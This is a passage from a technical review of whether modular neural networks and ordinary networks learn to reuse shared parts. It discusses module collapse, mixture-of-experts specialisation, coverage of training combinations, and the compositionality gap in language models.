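B's errors are 2.56 on doubling and 0.36 on copying. A starts slightly better on both, so the controller sends it every question, and A improves while B never changes. Training ends with one module that is wrong on both tasks and another that is never used, even though the controller chose the better module for every question. B would overtake A on copying once its weight passed 0.5, but only if the controller kept sending it copying questions while its answers were still worse.

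This feedback loop is called module collapse. The same loop helped Chang and colleagues' reducers specialise, but here the early lead covers every kind of question, not just one.

Collapse is one of five difficulties that Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) identified while training such systems, in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*. Another is instability at the start of training, when the controller has to judge modules that can't do anything yet. Some of their networks never recovered and did no better than guessing. Slowing the controller's learning often helped. A curriculum like the one Chang and colleagues used can also help if the training data have a natural order of difficulty.

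Overfitting is a third difficulty. In an example from Rosenbaum and colleagues, three modules multiply by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the controller can apply up to three in a row, which gives 19 different multipliers from 0.001 to 27. If the data follow one straight line with some noise, a controller that looks at each input can choose a different multiplier for each small region and fit the noise. They see collapse and overfitting as opposite errors, in which the controller distinguishes between inputs too little or too finely. In earlier work, controllers that saw only a task label avoided overfitting, but somebody has to supply the labels.

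The other two difficulties make it hard for the controller to judge the modules. Modules of different designs learn at different speeds, so the one that would end up best may look worst early on. The reinforcement learning methods that train controllers also assume a fixed set of actions, but here each action is a module that changes during training, so the controller's estimates of the modules go out of date.

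### Reassigning the examples

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, found a way to train modules that avoids collapse without a special reward for using all of them. Earlier methods had needed one. Their procedure keeps a record of which modules each training example uses:

1. Give every example a random selection of modules.
2. For a batch of examples, draw some alternative selections from the controller (ten per example in their language experiment). Keep the best of these and the current one, judged by how well the selection answers the example and how probable the controller makes it.
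3. Train the modules and the controller on the recorded selections for many gradient steps, then return to step 2.

In the doubling and copying example, the random start gives each module both kinds of question. If 60% of A's questions are doubling and 40% of B's are, then after enough updates A's weight is near 1.6 and B's is near 1.4. A now has the smaller error on doubling (0.16 against 0.36), and B has the smaller error on copying by the same margin. If the controller has no strong preference yet, the next reassignment sends all the doubling to A and all the copying to B, and the weights move to 2 and 1. Many gradient steps are needed between reassignments because the modules have to become different before comparing them is informative.

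The method perfectly solved a similar problem devised by Kirsch and colleagues, with one module learning to rotate points and the other to stretch them. On a small collection of English text, a network that chose one of 15 modules for each word reached a perplexity of 229.7 (perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better). A network with one fixed module scored 247.4, and one with three fixed modules scored 241.3, despite doing three times the computation. Some modules specialised in numerals, the beginnings of sentences or the word "the". But choosing three of the 15 modules gave 246.5, worse than using three fixed ones. On image classification, the modular network fitted the training images better than an undivided one but did no better on new images, because the controller overfitted. So the method prevented collapse, but the specialised modules brought only a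 modest benefit, and not on every task.

### When the right modules are known

To find out how far learned modules fall short of ideal ones, an experimenter needs data in which the ideal division is known. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated such data from rules. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which of R rules applies. The answer is

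y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. Under a rule with α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 5. In a version for recurrent networks, each rule is a way of updating a memory, and a new rule applies at every step of a sequence. A third version suits attention, the mechanism by which transformers look up information elsewhere in their input. There, each item's rule determines which other items to look up and how to combine what they contain.

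They compared four systems. All of them received the rule label, and the modular ones had exactly as many modules as there were rules.

| System | What decides how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| Undivided | There is only one network |
| Modular | A confidence score that each module computes from the numbers and the label |
| Modular, routed by rule | A controller that sees only the label |
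| Perfectly routed | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule |

With enough parameters, each system in the table can compute anything that the systems below it can. So if an undivided or a learned modular system does worse than the perfectly routed one, it is because training did not find a better solution that the system could represent.

Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately, because a system can avoid one problem and still have the other. Their worst-case collapse score is 1 − R × p, where p is the share of the work that goes to the least used module. One of their specialisation scores, inverse mutual information, is 0 when knowing the rule tells you exactly which module will act, and 1 when it tells you nothing. With two equally common rules, the scores work out as follows:

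| Division of work | Collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| A does everything | 1 | 1 |
| A and B each do half of both rules | 0 | 1 |
| A does 90% of rule 1 and 10% of rule 2, B does the rest | 0 | 0.47 |
| A does rule 1, B does rule 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why equal use of the modules is weak evidence of specialisation. A controller that chose at random would achieve it.

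The study trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules. The perfectly routed system won most of the comparisons, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. The ordinary modular system generally beat the undivided network, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided network did about as well or sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is where good specialisation would have been most useful. Routing by the label alone improved performance and reduced collapse, but specialisation improved only marginally. This last result counts most against learned modules, because the controller received only the information it needed, the system had the right number of modules, and training still didn't assign one module to each rule.

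These results support premise 4 for a learner that is given the right division, but count against it for one that has to learn the division. The experiment may understate how useful modules are. Every training step used fresh examples, whereas Chang and colleagues' modular learner had its clearest advantage on numerals when data were scarce. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings without tuning them for each model. Their tests beyond the training distribution used larger inputs or longer sequences, and none used a combination of rules held out of training.

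### What it takes to find the division

A theoretical argument suggests that the right division of a task among modules should greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a function varies along m independent directions of its input, and a learner needs ten examples along each direction to learn its shape. Without further assumptions, the learner needs about 10ᵐ examples to cover every combination, which is a billion for nine directions. If the function is a sum of parts that each depend on one direction, a module that receives only one of those directions doesn't have to cover the combinations.

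*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this in a model where the number of examples needed grows exponentially with m for an undivided network but doesn't depend on m for a suitably modular one. The proof treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification, and assumes that the correct answer is a sum of module outputs, each computed from a low-dimensional view of the input.

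On one of Boopathy and colleagues' tasks, predicting a sum of waves that each run in their own hidden direction, ordinary training left a modular network with random starting weights behind an undivided one, although the modular design matched the task. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks, and so they choose the input directions each module starts with before normal training begins. Their method searches for the directions along which the training data can be fitted with the smallest weights, because they expect the wrong directions to require larger weights. Modules initialised this way beat both baselines and did nearly as well as modules given the true directions, but the amount of data needed still rose with m, contrary to the theory.

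The ranking of the baselines also depended on the task. On a variant where each part depended on the distance from a hidden point, the undivided network's test error was 1.30, the ordinary modular network's was 0.56, and the new method's was 0.39. In another test, the network had to classify several photographs joined into one input. The new method succeeded on combinations of classes that never occurred together in training. But these modules work side by side and the network adds up their outputs, so the results provide little evidence about subproblems that feed into one another.

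In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied when a module will specialise. They used linear networks, whose training they could solve mathematically. In one dataset, eight objects differ in three yes-or-no features, such as large or small, and each object also has a unique marker for its position. Some of the required outputs depend only on the features. A network that used only the features could learn those outputs from three suitable examples, whereas one that relied on the position markers would have to be trained on all eight objects. For the network that used only the features, four randomly chosen objects would be enough 91% of the time.

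In every dataset of this family, an undivided network came to rely partly on the markers. Giving the two kinds of output separate modules helped when both modules saw all of the input, but only completely separating both inputs and outputs solved the problem. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should learn to recognise red. If many of its red images also show a Ferrari logo, it will learn about cars as well, and will look for car-like features when the task is to find a red ball.

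They tested the idea on nonlinear networks with pictures of three handwritten digits in a row. The network had to report each digit separately and identify the whole number out of a thousand possibilities. Its reports of the separate digits generalized poorly to new pictures when both outputs shared layers, but well when each output had its own. In both settings, though, the researchers made the separation themselves. The theory also counts any reliance on the wrong features as failure, whereas Chang and colleagues' learner extrapolated with imperfect specialists.

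Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a fully connected network to compute a different function of each of four inputs. Many solutions to this task mix the inputs in the early layers and separate them again later, and both ordinary training and training with noise of a constant size produced mixed solutions. When the noise in each simulated neuron grew with the neuron's activity, the network developed four separate channels without being instructed to. Mixed solutions depend on unwanted signals cancelling exactly, and this noise disrupts the cancellation.

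Because the noise also makes learning less accurate, Qian and colleagues derived a penalty that produced separate channels without any noise in training. The penalty multiplies the square of a neuron's activity by the squares of its outgoing weights.

But the number of examples needed before the channels appeared grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the training data must include enough nearby points to show that an output doesn't respond to the other inputs. If ten examples are enough to learn one of the functions, a learner given the division needs about ten for all four, while one that has to discover the division needs tens of thousands. The penalty makes a network use a modular solution once there are enough data to identify one, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to find it.

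Networks that start out modular can generalize well from partial data. Qian and colleagues trained several networks on a bell-shaped surface, using only the two opposite quarters of a disc where both coordinates have the same sign. A network with a separate channel for each coordinate was usually just as accurate on the other two quarters, while networks without separate channels were not. In two or three runs out of twenty, however, the modular network learned a different surface that matched the training data but had a ridge in the quarters left out of training, so even the right division did not fully determine the answer.

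### What the experts in language models do

The most widely used modular networks are mixture-of-experts language models. In each layer, many parallel blocks called experts replace a single block of the network. A small controller, the router, scores the experts for every token (a word or word fragment), and only the highest-scoring few run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Developers choose this design mainly to save computation, since the model can store far more parameters than it uses at any one time.

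These models can also collapse, so developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. As in the two-module table, equal use does not show whether the experts have specialised, and researchers in 2026 disagree about what the experts specialise in.

Specialisation by subject looks weak. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most heavily used experts across nine subject areas, such as law, biology and mathematics, in three models. The average overlap was about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sets; two sets of eight experts that share seven would score 0.78. The same small group accounted for most expert use in every subject and seemed to handle sentence structure and the framework of reasoning, while less-used experts held subject knowledge. The analysis mostly recorded routing at the last token of each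 question, which may overstate the overlap because multiple-choice questions tend to end alike.

Narrower specialists seem to exist. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, based on the passages where each had its largest effect. Many were described as performing small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the endings of chemical names. To check the descriptions, the researchers wrote new sentences meant to activate 30 of the experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight in its layer at promoting the expected word. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time.

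In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that an expert usually has several unrelated jobs of this kind. They identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had one speciality, its 20 features would fall into one group, and if the features were random they would fall into about 17. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open model. This is compatible with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who looked at the passages where an expert was most influential and could have missed its other jobs.

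Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts take on a mixture of unrelated jobs. Unrelated jobs rarely come up together, so an expert can hold several with little interference. Also, a batch of training text may cover only a few subjects, so a penalty for unequal use spreads each subject over many experts. If they are right, this penalty, the standard protection against collapse, discourages experts from specialising by subject.

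Other studies question whether the experts are the right place to look for specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a router applies a linear formula to a token's internal representation, so tokens with similar representations get similar experts. On this view, any specialisation comes from how the rest of the network represents text. They also found that unrelated inputs could activate nearly identical experts in the deeper layers. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that the directions different experts respond to overlap heavily in six models. But routing wasn't arbitrary. When the earlier choices for a token were held fixed, the next expert chosen fitted better than a substitute in all 39 comparisons.

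An expert that closes brackets in every LaTeX document reuses a solution to a small subproblem across tasks. But each expert belongs to one layer and can run at most once while the model produces a token. By contrast, Chang and colleagues' learner could apply one reducer 99 times in a row, and the layers in Kirsch and colleagues' networks shared a pool of modules. A mixture-of-experts model that needs an operation at two depths has to learn it in both layers, much as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice.

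Developers who want experts that work as separate parts have to train for it. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that picks a subset of experts for each document and restricts every token in the document to that subset. Since a document usually stays on one subject, this should produce groups of experts that are usable alone, without anyone labelling the subjects. The groups would still be divided by subject, such as biology, rather than by operation, such as multiplication.

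None of these studies trained a model on some pairings of operations and tested it on others, so there is no direct evidence that narrow experts help with new combinations. Running only a few experts for each token saves computation whether or not they specialise in anything a person would recognise. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs eight of its 128.

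## Can an ordinary network find the shared parts if scaled up?

Learned modules rarely divide the work well, and the case for them would be even weaker if an undivided network could find the shared parts without them. Redhardt and colleagues argue that it can if it is large enough and trains on enough well-chosen tasks. This is the most direct objection to the critique's case against single learners. Premise 3, that such a learner need not isolate the shared solutions, can still be true, but the critique also depends on undivided networks struggling in practice, and many of them didn't in these experiments.

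### A plain network on a large family of tasks

The experiments used the task family described earlier, in which every task blends a few weight matrices from a fixed set. The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. It usually had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Given 16 numbers and a description of the task, it had to output the 16 numbers that the task assigns to that input. Its design did not separate the task's modules from one another.

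Redhardt and colleagues trained a network on some selections of modules and tested it on others. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that its answers explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average. They held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the selections. If each task combines six of 32 modules, there are 906,192 selections, and holding out 99.9% leaves about 900 for training. Each module still appears in about 170 of those, so the network gets plenty of evidence about every module even though most combinations are missing from its training.

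Scores on held-out selections of modules rose with the number of training tasks, whether the experimenters increased that number by adding modules, combining more of them per task or holding out a smaller share. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks in the family. Given enough training tasks, wider and deeper networks also did better, which is more surprising because a larger network has more room to memorise its training tasks.

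The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and three per task, R² was 1.00 when the description was the plain list of module strengths, a rotated version of that list or a sentence in English. It was between 0.95 and 0.98 when the description scrambled the list or consisted only of examples of the task, though some of these descriptions needed a larger network. The pattern was the same in a second family of tasks, in which the network chose moves in a grid world to suit a mixture of preferences, but scores were lower, with 92% accuracy for simple descriptions and 82% to 84% for scrambled ones.

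These results are limited because the data were synthetic and because Redhardt and colleagues counted training tasks rather than training examples, drawing fresh inputs throughout training. Qian and colleagues, who did count examples, found that the number needed to discover a division could grow exponentially.

A transformer still reached the same standard with fewer training tasks than the perceptron, and Redhardt and colleagues accept that built-in assumptions matter for data efficiency. These points are compatible with a weaker form of premise 4, in which a suitable architecture reduces the data needed but isn't essential.

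### Why the network needn't be huge

A network that stored every selection of modules separately would have to grow with the number of selections. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a much smaller network exists. A perceptron with on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons can reproduce every task in a family with M modules, to within an error of ε. The theorem assumes that inputs and weights are bounded and that module strengths add up to at most 1.

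The construction follows the way a task computes its answer:

1. Blend the modules. Each weight of the task is a sum of the corresponding module weights, multiplied by the module strengths. The strengths are part of the input, so a single layer can compute these sums. With 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, there are 256 blended weights, however many modules there are.
2. Multiply each blended weight by its input. A network of this kind can't multiply two of its own signals exactly, but xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so it only has to approximate squares. With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives (1.21 − 0.01)/4 = 0.3. The network can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with n straight segments, and the error is then at most 1/(4n²). Ten segments give an error of 0.0025, and a hundred give 0.000025. This is the source of the 1/√ε term.
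3. Add up the products, replace negative totals with zero and apply the final weights, exactly as the task does.

Adding a module adds one number to the list of strengths and one term to each sum, but no further multiplications. Doubling the number of modules, M, from 16 to 32 multiplies the number of possible selections of three modules by nearly nine, but only doubles the part of the network that depends on M.

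The theorem shows that a good set of parameters exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open, but suggest that training tends to produce simple solutions and that memorising becomes the more complicated solution as the family grows. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It found that parts of a network with a single, reusable meaning emerged only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities, and that neither scale nor a low training loss guaranteed them. The two results can both be right, because the structure inside a network is a different measure from its accuracy on held-out combinations.

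### What the training tasks have to cover

Scale can't help if the training tasks leave the answer undetermined. Suppose four parts have the hidden values a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, and each task is to add two of them. Training contains only a + b = 3 and c + d = 7. A learner that gets c and d right but learns a = 2 and b = 1 gets both sums right, but it answers 5 for a + c instead of 4.

| Sums in training | What remains undetermined | Unseen sums that are determined |
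|---|---|---|
| a + b, c + d | a against b, and c against d | None |
| a + b, b + c, c + d | a and c can rise while b and d fall by the same amount | a + d |
| a + b, a + c, b + c, c + d | Nothing | a + d, b + d |

With all four sums, adding a + b = 3 to a + c = 4 and subtracting b + c = 5 gives 2a = 2. So a is 1, and the other values follow.

Redhardt and colleagues call the training tasks connected if no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. The two sums in the first row fail this condition because a and b never appear with c or d. The three sums in the second row meet it, but a + c could still be anything. So connected tasks are necessary but not always enough, and Redhardt and colleagues claim only that their family generally requires them.

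In their family, the strengths of the modules also vary. If training includes a + b = 3 and ½a + b = 2.5, then a must be 1, even though a and b never appear with the other parts. But varying the strengths wouldn't help in the earlier example with two hidden neurons, where modules a and b each gave |x| alone and together gave either 2|x| or 0. Scaling either module only scales |x|, so the training tasks have to include the two modules together.

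The experiments supported this analysis. Networks generalized poorly when training left out one of the modules or split them into two groups that were never combined. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare lowered the scores noticeably. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize the few tasks in which a rare module appears.

### More combinations or more data?

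More data doesn't necessarily cover more combinations. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs are rare or absent, including plausible ones such as "melted apple". In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effect of the amount of data from that of the variety of combinations. They trained an image network, ResNet-50, to name two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape.

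When each property had three values and each value was paired with two values of the other property, training covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost always right on those six, but accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the other three. When Uselis and colleagues paired each value with only one other and then quadrupled the number of images, the drop remained between 60% and 80%. But with only one pairing per value, colour and shape always change together, so no learner could tell from the images which property a label refers to. The test therefore shows that more images can't make up for missing combinations, but not whether they help when training covers enough combinations.

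Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They kept the total number of training images fixed and varied how many of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours appeared in training. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose as training covered more combinations, even though each combination in training then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 24 of the 32 combinations in training, the models drew every remaining combination correctly.

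The number of partners each part appears with in training seems to matter more than the share of combinations covered. Sethi and colleagues repeated the test with four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours. Accuracy was about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. This may explain an apparent conflict between the other two studies. Uselis and colleagues needed over 75% of the combinations in training to exceed 90% accuracy on most datasets, whereas Redhardt and colleagues trained on tiny shares of very large families, which can still give each module hundreds of partners.

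When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, accuracy stayed low even with 75% of the combinations in training, and in most of the images, objects touched and merged. The models also did badly when a single property fell outside its training range. After training on images of two to seven circles, they drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine, and more training images didn't help.

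Some combinations of parts are more useful for training than others. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes a family of 64 tasks with three parts each. If each part has four options, there are 48 possible pairs of options from different parts. Each task contains three pairs, so 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair exactly once. In the paper's experiments, training on such a set gave 78.2% success on unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. With few or moderately many demonstrations, concentrating them on the 16 tasks worked better than spreading them over all 64.

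Uselis and colleagues proved that very few combinations can be enough to determine the rest if a network represents, for example, a coloured shape as a colour vector plus a shape vector. The representation of a red circle is then red square − blue square + blue circle, so a network that has seen those three can work it out. With ten colours and ten shapes, showing each colour with two shapes and each shape with two colours takes 20 combinations, and these determine the other 80. This resembles the second row of the table of sums, which left a + c and b + d undetermined, but that ambiguity does no harm here because a colour never pairs with another colour. The pairings must connect all the colours and shapes, however. If two colours appear only with two of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, the examples don't determine the combinations that cross the two groups.

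Large pretrained image models have this additive structure only in part. Using two partners per value, Uselis and colleagues classified some properties with over 90% accuracy from the features of two widely used models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but neither was close to perfect on every property. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), most models failed even in the mildest setting, which left out the fewest values of each property.

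### How few training tasks can be enough?

As described earlier, Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that about D ln(100DT) random training tasks are enough to learn a family of Dᵀ tasks, each a sequence of T steps with D possible settings per step. The learner in their proof first identifies the settings behind each training task, then uses worked examples of a new task to rule out settings until one is left at each step.

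The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules for each step, including the true ones, and that the training tasks are independent and uniformly random. For parity with 15 bits and seven secret positions, it requires about 92 worked examples of each new task.

Transformers that learned to write out the running parities came close to this in practice. After training on 122 of the 6,435 tasks in that family, they were over 95% accurate on unseen ones, and 122 tasks were also enough for shorter versions with three to six secret positions. In a smaller family of 45 tasks, transformers that had to answer without writing out these steps did only slightly better than chance, however many of the tasks they trained on.

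Random sampling of the training tasks was also essential. In a test with ten bits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that contained both positions 4 and 6, and the network still reached 96.2% accuracy on the removed tasks. When they removed every task in which the second secret position was 5, accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, about the same as guessing. Position 5 had appeared in training as the first and third secret position, but the network didn't carry this over to the second step. Both results are to be expected from the proof, whose counting argument requires every setting to appear at every step but doesn't require particular pairs of settings to appear together.

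In another experiment, networks translated a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks they needed grew in proportion to the chain's length, whereas the theorem predicts much slower, logarithmic growth. Abedsoltan and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate over the steps, which the proof doesn't capture because it assumes unlimited examples.

### Reading the parts out of the network

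If an ordinary network solves unseen combinations, it may have isolated the shared parts internally. Redhardt and colleagues tested this with a linear decoder, which uses weighted sums of a hidden layer's activity to predict the module strengths. When the network received only examples of a task, a decoder applied directly to those examples did worse than always guessing the average (R² −0.23). A decoder applied to the third layer reached an R² of 0.90, so the network had inferred the module strengths from the examples.

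The more accurately a decoder could recover the modules from a network, the better the network generalized, across model sizes and held-out shares. In networks that failed, the decoder could no longer read the task description from the deeper layers, even when the description was the plain list. The relation was looser in four image generators, tested on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. How well a decoder could recover the ingredients explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success between kinds of prompt.

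Uselis and colleagues found that readable parts did not ensure that a network handled new combinations well. When training included 25% to 75% of the combinations, linear classifiers could identify each property from the network's features with about 100% accuracy, but the network itself was only 60% to 80% accurate on new combinations. They fitted these classifiers on every combination, including the ones the network had never seen. Redhardt and colleagues fitted their decoder on training tasks only, so it also had to generalize to new combinations. A high score on this stricter test is nearly the same result as the network's own success, so the correlation between the two is weaker evidence about what causes that success than it seems.

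*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network can have compositional representations and still fail because it may build them only for combinations it has seen. The paper discusses a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made mistakes when it was the object.

### When success is guaranteed

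*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a network to be certain to succeed on new combinations, which none of these experiments establishes. The proof was checked by computer in Lean 4. The condition applies to tasks with a decomposition in which every input that a component receives in testing has also occurred in training. The network's computation must have the same structure as some such decomposition. On the training data, each internal value must correspond to exactly one value in the decomposition, and different internal values must correspond to different ones.

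Li's example uses XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The task is to compute z = x₁ XOR x₂ and then y = z XOR x₃. Training leaves out two of the eight inputs, 100 and 110, so whenever x₁ is 1 in training, x₃ is also 1.

A network with the right structure computes a hidden value h from x₁ and x₂, then combines h with x₃. If h takes a different value for each of the four pairs of x₁ and x₂, the network can still fit all the training data, but the input 100 gives its second stage a combination of h and x₃ that never occurred in training. If h instead has the same value for 10 and 01, which have the same z, that combination already occurred in the training example 010. Li encouraged this merging by adding noise to h and penalising large values of h.

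Over 25 runs, this network was 100% accurate on the two held-out inputs, while an undivided network was always wrong. Removing the noise and penalty also reduced accuracy to zero, and so did removing the training examples 001 and 011. Without those examples, the rule "y equals x₂" fits all the remaining ones but gives the wrong answer on both held-out inputs.

This supports the critique less than it seems to, because Li's condition is weaker than it looks. To prove the condition necessary, Li assumes that a guarantee requires the network's own components to have received all their test inputs in training. A network that satisfies this assumption and answers everything correctly is itself a valid decomposition, so it automatically matches at least one, though not necessarily the one a designer had in mind. Li also notes that a network without a guarantee is not bound to fail. The perceptrons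 of Redhardt and colleagues can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to trust them on untested combinations.

### When one step feeds the next

In Redhardt and colleagues' family of tasks, the modules act together and the network adds their contributions. Arithmetic and most other composite tasks have steps that depend on earlier results, and the evidence for undivided networks is much worse on such tasks. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of functions applied to six-letter strings. In one dataset, each function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters. They trained on 80% of the function sequences and tested on the other 20%.

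Transformers that had to give the final string directly scored zero on unseen sequences, even with only two functions. Larger, 12-layer models showed similar trends. Transformers that learned to write out the string after each function were nearly perfect.

Missing information doesn't explain the zero, because suitable training sequences determine the answer for a learner that assumes two reversible steps. Suppose training includes "A then B", "A then C" and "D then B", and the test is "D then C". Each substitution can be undone, so a learner can apply "D then B", undo "A then B", and apply "A then C". The As and Bs cancel, which leaves "D then C". The direct transformers didn't find this answer. As with mixture-of-experts models, part of the difficulty may be that a network has to learn an operation again for each depth at which it needs it.

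Some earlier successes of direct models may have been illusory. Sorting a string and then moving every letter one place forward in the alphabet usually gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. If a benchmark trains on one order and tests on the other, the test is scored as a new combination even though the network has already learned the function. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, direct models scored 70% when every test sequence had such an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. This objection doesn't apply to the work of Redhardt and colleagues, because their definition requires different selections and strengths to give different functions.

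Coverage affected both kinds of transformer. Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the difference between training and testing in how often each function appeared at each position, and accuracy fell steadily. It fell faster on the dataset with equivalent sequences, which they attribute to shortcuts that the equivalences encourage.

Changing the number of functions was even harder. On the random substitutions, direct models failed at every length they hadn't trained on. Models that wrote out their steps did well near the training length, but their accuracy varied widely further from it. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage, because functions appear at different positions and next to different neighbours when the length changes. Redhardt and colleagues didn't test this kind of transfer, since their held-out tasks came from the same family as the training tasks and combined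 no more modules.

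## Do language models combine skills they learned separately?

The transformers that failed on unseen pairs of letter substitutions were small and had learned only substitutions. Language models are also single learners, but their training text exercises most of the skills that a composite question needs. This makes them a good test of whether an undivided network learns to combine skills once it has enough of them. In experiments up to 2026, they combined skills unreliably when they had to answer immediately. Reinforcement learning helped a good deal when the training problems also required combining skills, but practising the skills one at a time mostly wasn't enough.

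### Right on each step, wrong on the whole

"Heartbreak Hotel" is a song by Elvis Presley, who was born in 1935. A model that gives both facts on request may still get the year wrong when asked, "What year was the singer of 'Heartbreak Hotel' born?" The compositionality gap measures how often this happens. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write the singer of song x as f(x) and the singer's birth year as g(f(x)). Among the questions where a model gets both steps right separately, the gap is the share it gets wrong when asked to go directly from x to g(f(x)). If a model knows both facts for 200 songs but gives the right year for only 120 of them when given only the title, its gap is 40%.

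Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 kinds of task. One task asks for the German translation of a word's opposite, so that "philosophical" leads to "practical" and then "praktisch". Another requires adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by the test question.

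Llama 3 with three billion parameters, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of questions on which it knew both steps did not correlate with the share on which it could also combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
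| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (writes a chain of thought first) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (writes a chain of thought first) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the last, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. The two models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps than their counterparts from the same developer. The cause is hard to identify for o4-mini, because OpenAI has not published its design and both OpenAI models can call external tools. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

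Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the gap counts only questions whose steps the model got right. Part of it may come from failing to recognise the task. The prompts usually didn't name the two steps, so a model had to infer from ten titles and ten years that the answer was the singer's year of birth rather than, say, the year of the song's release. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that success on a composite task in the prompt depends crucially on recognising the composition and matching each basic skill to the right step.

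### What the network computes on the way

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the list of numbers that represents the token. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined these intermediate lists with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to the numbers from an earlier layer and ranks words as if the network had stopped there.

On some tasks, both steps appeared in the ranking. When Llama 3 gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite itself rose towards the top in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. On other tasks, the intermediate answer never appeared. The model went from a film to its director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director. Even two nearly identical tasks, adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling, differed in this way. In 82% of the questions examined, the trace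 of the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

The model could be right whether or not a trace of the intermediate answer appeared, and the strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy. How the network represents the words involved was a better predictor of whether the intermediate answer appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed list of numbers that, added to the representation of the question, would land near the representation of the answer. The better this shortcut fitted a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared. The fit accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between tasks in how often it appeared.

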